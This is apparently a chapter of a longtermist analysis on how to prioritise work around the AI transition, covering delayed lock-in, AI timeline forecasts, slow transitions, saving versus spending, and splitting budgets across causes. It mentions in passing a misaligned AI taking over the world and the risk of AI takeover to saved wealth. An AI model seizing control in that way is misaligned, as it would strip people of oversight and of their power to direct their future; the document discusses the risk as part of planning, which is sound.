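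### Lock-in that comes late, in stages or never

Lock-in might also come long after the transition. If no power became secure until 40 years after the transition ended, an effect that fades at 1 per cent a year would keep 67 per cent of its strength, and one that fades at 10 per cent would keep about 2 per cent. After 200 years, the slower-fading effect would be down to 14 per cent and the other would be almost entirely gone. The effects of work on the transition would fade too. A campaign that decided which company led in 2035 would achieve little in the long run if that lead had disappeared by 2100 and lock-in came in 2150.

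The long-run future does not have to become fixed all at once. MacAskill expects lasting effects from events such as the first AI-enforced institutions, the settlement of space, the first immortal people and the design of new kinds of beings. These could happen decades apart. If three such events each settled 40 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, the first would settle 40 per cent of the original total, the second 24 per cent and the third 14 per cent, leaving 22 per cent open. Someone who had no influence on the first event could still affect the others.

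But the winners of an early contest may decide the later ones. If a world government already exists when space settlement begins, it will choose who gets the star systems. If several powers are still competing, the allocation will be a new contest, and laws or treaties that survived the transition could affect it. So whether later opportunities exist depends a good deal on whether the transition concentrates power.

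If lock-in never comes and influence keeps fading as it does today, people who care about the far future have no special reason to work on AI. They would do better to judge each action by its effects over the next few centuries.

Michael Aird thought that many people in effective altruism ignored these possibilities, and he made three complaints about their reasoning in his exchange with Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had called lock-in technology the most compelling reason to expect predictable lasting effects, and one of Aird's complaints was that others treated it as the only reason. That is a mistake because in Tarsney's randomly drifting society, a push lasts in expectation without any lock-in.

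Aird also complained that people overlooked lock-in events after the transition, which they might influence by other means, such as building lasting political systems. He objected that they treated a substantial chance that lock-in technology will soon follow transformative AI as a near-certainty.

Aird suspected that most of them did this without noticing, because a few leading thinkers had considered the questions and everyone else had picked up a simplified version of their conclusions. He still thought longtermists should spend more on lock-in events before or around the transition than on other ways of influencing what comes later. But he wanted some of the money to go elsewhere and people to know that the matter was open to debate.

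### When forecasters expect AI to arrive

Forecasts of AI's arrival differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts in August 2026. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

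The project's preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimates that they now work twice as fast as they would without AI, that the gain (the speed multiple minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If programmers are now only 1.04 times as fast, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

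Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement reassuring, but it is less so because the same people chose the uncertain parameters for all three methods. The project partly acknowledges this problem, saying it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the group says its forecasts have become slightly earlier since. All the August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay, such as one imposed by governments, would make the dates later.

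Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when developers will announce the first "general AI system". To qualify, a single system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a Manifold betting market that copies the Metaculus question. In August 2025 the forecasters' median was July 2032. By July 2026 it had moved about 20 months earlier, to November 2030.

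The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date, from a survey in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. These figures imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

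The same panel seems to expect large effects before AGI in this demanding sense. On average, its experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to or greater than that of agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. They may be too cautious. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

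In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | AI companies value AI coders above their human engineers | 60 per cent by January 2030, 80 per cent by January 2035 |
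| Metaculus | One system passes a long Turing test and other tests | Median of November 2030 |
| Forethought (Ord) | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of progress | Median of 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | AI beats most professionals in every desk job at moderate cost | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The first milestone could come well before a transformation. Halstead's model allows for anything from less than six months to more than ten years between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Different definitions therefore explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between the forecast dates.

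Ord thinks people should respond to such disagreement by spreading their probability over a broad range of dates. He uses an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo to show why a single date misleads. Kokotajlo gave AI as good as top experts a 28 per cent chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A plan that works only in the most likely term would fail about two times out of three.

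### A slow or uneven transition

The date of AI's arrival matters less if nothing dramatic happens then. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform economies and societies over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful applications, and people and firms adopting those applications. Laboratories may improve their models every few months, but a hospital still has to reorganise its work and satisfy its regulators before it can rely on the models.

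Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear an existential catastrophe, she said, think AI could overturn society within one or five years, and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten.

Cotra traces the disagreement to which part of history each side looks at. Electricity, radio and computers all arrived while rich economies grew at about 2 per cent a year, and none visibly raised that rate. But over ten thousand years growth has sped up, from perhaps 0.1 per cent a year in 3000 BC. Those who expect another acceleration argue that it will come once AI and robots can do everything needed to make more AI and robots. Cotra leans towards this side. She expects AI that beats top experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and thinks it could control the machinery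 needed to reproduce itself within another year or two.

A slow transition gives influence more time to fade. Suppose the decay rate falls steadily from its usual level to almost nothing during the transition, and that the transition does no other damage. An effect that starts out fading at 10 per cent a year then keeps 78 per cent of its strength if the transition takes five years, but only 8 per cent if it takes fifty. An effect that starts out fading at 1 per cent a year keeps 98 per cent over five years and 78 per cent over fifty. A slow transition therefore favours durable work over campaigns with quick results, as a late one does.

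A slow transition also weakens the strong bottleneck claim. Over fifty years, voters could replace governments many times, courts could adapt existing laws to AI, and a reform that failed in the first decade could succeed in the third. No single set of conditions at AI's arrival would decide everything. But a slow transition can still end in lock-in. If AI took until 2090 to spread through the economy and the military, a government could then try to use it to entrench itself, and the institutions that had survived until then would help determine whether it succeeded.

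A late AI transition would also happen in a different world. Ord points out that American export controls may have backfired by 2035, having given China thirteen years to build its own chip industry. A crash could have ruined today's leading AI companies, and public opinion may permit regulation that no politician would propose now. People who had warned of imminent transformation may have lost credibility. He concludes that anyone who takes a late transition seriously should be less keen on plans tailored to today's companies and governments.

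### Spending now or saving for later

If better opportunities will come later, it may be best to save for them. MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) examines the claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. He measures a time's influence by how much good a unit of resources does if spent then instead of invested. The claim would be true or nearly so if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, or if society will soon lock in its values.

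MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim that ours is the most influential time. The first is that the claim is very unlikely before considering any specific evidence, because a long future contains many times that could be the most influential. If civilisation lasts ten thousand centuries, for example, a century picked at random has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being the most influential. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if ours is that century than if it isn't would raise the chance only to about 1 per cent. The second is that people's ability to influence events has grown as they have learned more, and will probably keep growing. Few people in 1600 could have known how to improve the world of 2000, and people in 2100 may know far more than anyone does today.

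But the present century is not a random pick. If the long-run outcome is still open, and has a 10 per cent chance of being settled in each century it remains open, then it has a 10 per cent chance of being settled in this one, however many centuries follow. MacAskill's later view that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century also makes the present look special. If the other two thirds disappeared evenly over the remaining 9,999 centuries, this century would account for about 5,000 times as much of the variance as each later one. This doesn't contradict the earlier paper outright, because a century could settle a great deal even if so many powerful people were competing to steer it that one more donation achieved little.

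Whether to save also depends on how soon the opportunity may close. If money earns a real return g and the opportunity has a chance c of closing within a year, waiting a year is worthwhile when

(1 + g) × (1 − c) > 1

At a return of 5 per cent, saving is worthwhile only if c, the annual chance that the opportunity closes, is below about 4.8 per cent. If the opportunity closes when transformative AI arrives, c is the annual chance of that arrival. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, or 4.4 per cent a year, so saving is barely worthwhile. Kokotajlo gives a 28 per cent chance for the current presidential term, or about 11 per cent a year, which makes saving a bad idea. Ord adds that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so a given sum should also achieve more today.

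Savings meant for use after the transition are as exposed to AI takeover and taxation as any other wealth. Even if they survive, the influence they can buy depends on the owner's share of all wealth, so a fund that doubles every year gains no influence if everyone else's wealth doubles too. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover, a 70 per cent chance that property rights then survive, and a 50 per cent chance that an important question is still open afterwards. Saved money would be useful in about a quarter of cases, so to match spending it now, it would have to do about four times as much good in those cases as it does today.

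People can also save by training others and building organisations. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. He forecasts an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before transformative AI arrives, so the risk of early arrival reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. Such investments are most useful before or during the transition, because a trained researcher may have little to contribute once AI does all research better.

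### The debate over other causes

On the Effective Altruism Forum, people who argue about short AI timelines and other causes often answer different questions. Defenders of other causes mostly argue that AI won't make their work useless. Bednets last about three years, so AI can't undercut a donation for nets unless it transforms the world very soon. If AI spreads knowledge of how to make biological weapons, restrictions on their ingredients become more valuable. A field that stops work until the effects of AI are clear may lose the experts it will need afterwards.

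Critics reply that a health project may keep all its value and still be a poor use of money if work on AI does ten times as much good. They say people should ask whether other work would do much more good, not only whether their present work is still useful. One contributor argued that about nineteen in twenty longtermists should work on AI, and that spreading effort across causes makes sense only if the causes are comparable. Others answered that a nuclear war or a pandemic would affect whether, when and how anyone builds AGI.

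The dispute is particularly sharp for animal advocates. If AI makes meat without animals cheap and excellent, today's campaigns for better farms will have no lasting effect. But most people now tolerate practices such as force-feeding geese, and an AI that adopted their values might tolerate them too. One advocate feared this but doubted that public opinion could change in time, and suggested trying to influence AI developers instead. That work would still be for animals, but it would be more closely tied to the AI transition.

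Personal circumstances also matter. A student who put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25 per cent decided not to rush into the field, because rushing would leave him with shallow skills if AI came later. He was willing to give up the quarter of his possible impact that depended on AI arriving early.

### An illustration of how to divide effort

The two-rate model shows how these disagreements could affect a budget. As an invented example, suppose narrow work, which targets AI directly, has a surviving share q of 0.5. Broad work, such as improving institutions in general, has a q of 0 if the strong bottleneck claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. If both are equally likely, the expected q for broad work is 0.1, so broad work needs five times the initial effect per dollar to match narrow work.

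If p is the probability that the strong claim is true, the required multiple is:

0.5 / (0.2 × (1 − p))

The multiple is 2.5 if the strong claim is certainly false (p = 0), 5 if p is 50 per cent, 25 if p is 90 per cent and 250 if p is 99 per cent. Aird complained that people round high probabilities up to certainty. Doing that here makes the multiple infinite, so no broad project could ever be worth funding.

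A community doesn't have to put everything into the better option, because the best projects of each kind get money first and later ones achieve less. If each doubling of spending on either kind of work adds the same amount of initial effect, the best division at even odds is five sixths for narrow work and one sixth for broad work. At 99 per cent, broad work should get less than half a per cent. These are shares of everyone's combined spending, so a single donor should give to whichever kind currently has less than its share.

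The multiple of five also assumes that both effects fade equally fast before AI arrives. If narrow work fades at 10 per cent a year and broad work at 1 per cent, the arrival date can change which is more valuable. If AI arrives in 2038, Ord's median, broad work needs only about 1.7 times the initial effect of narrow work to match it, but if AI arrives in 2050, the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, narrow work needs the larger initial effect, by about the same factor. Equal initial effects would be worth the same if AI arrives in about 18 years.
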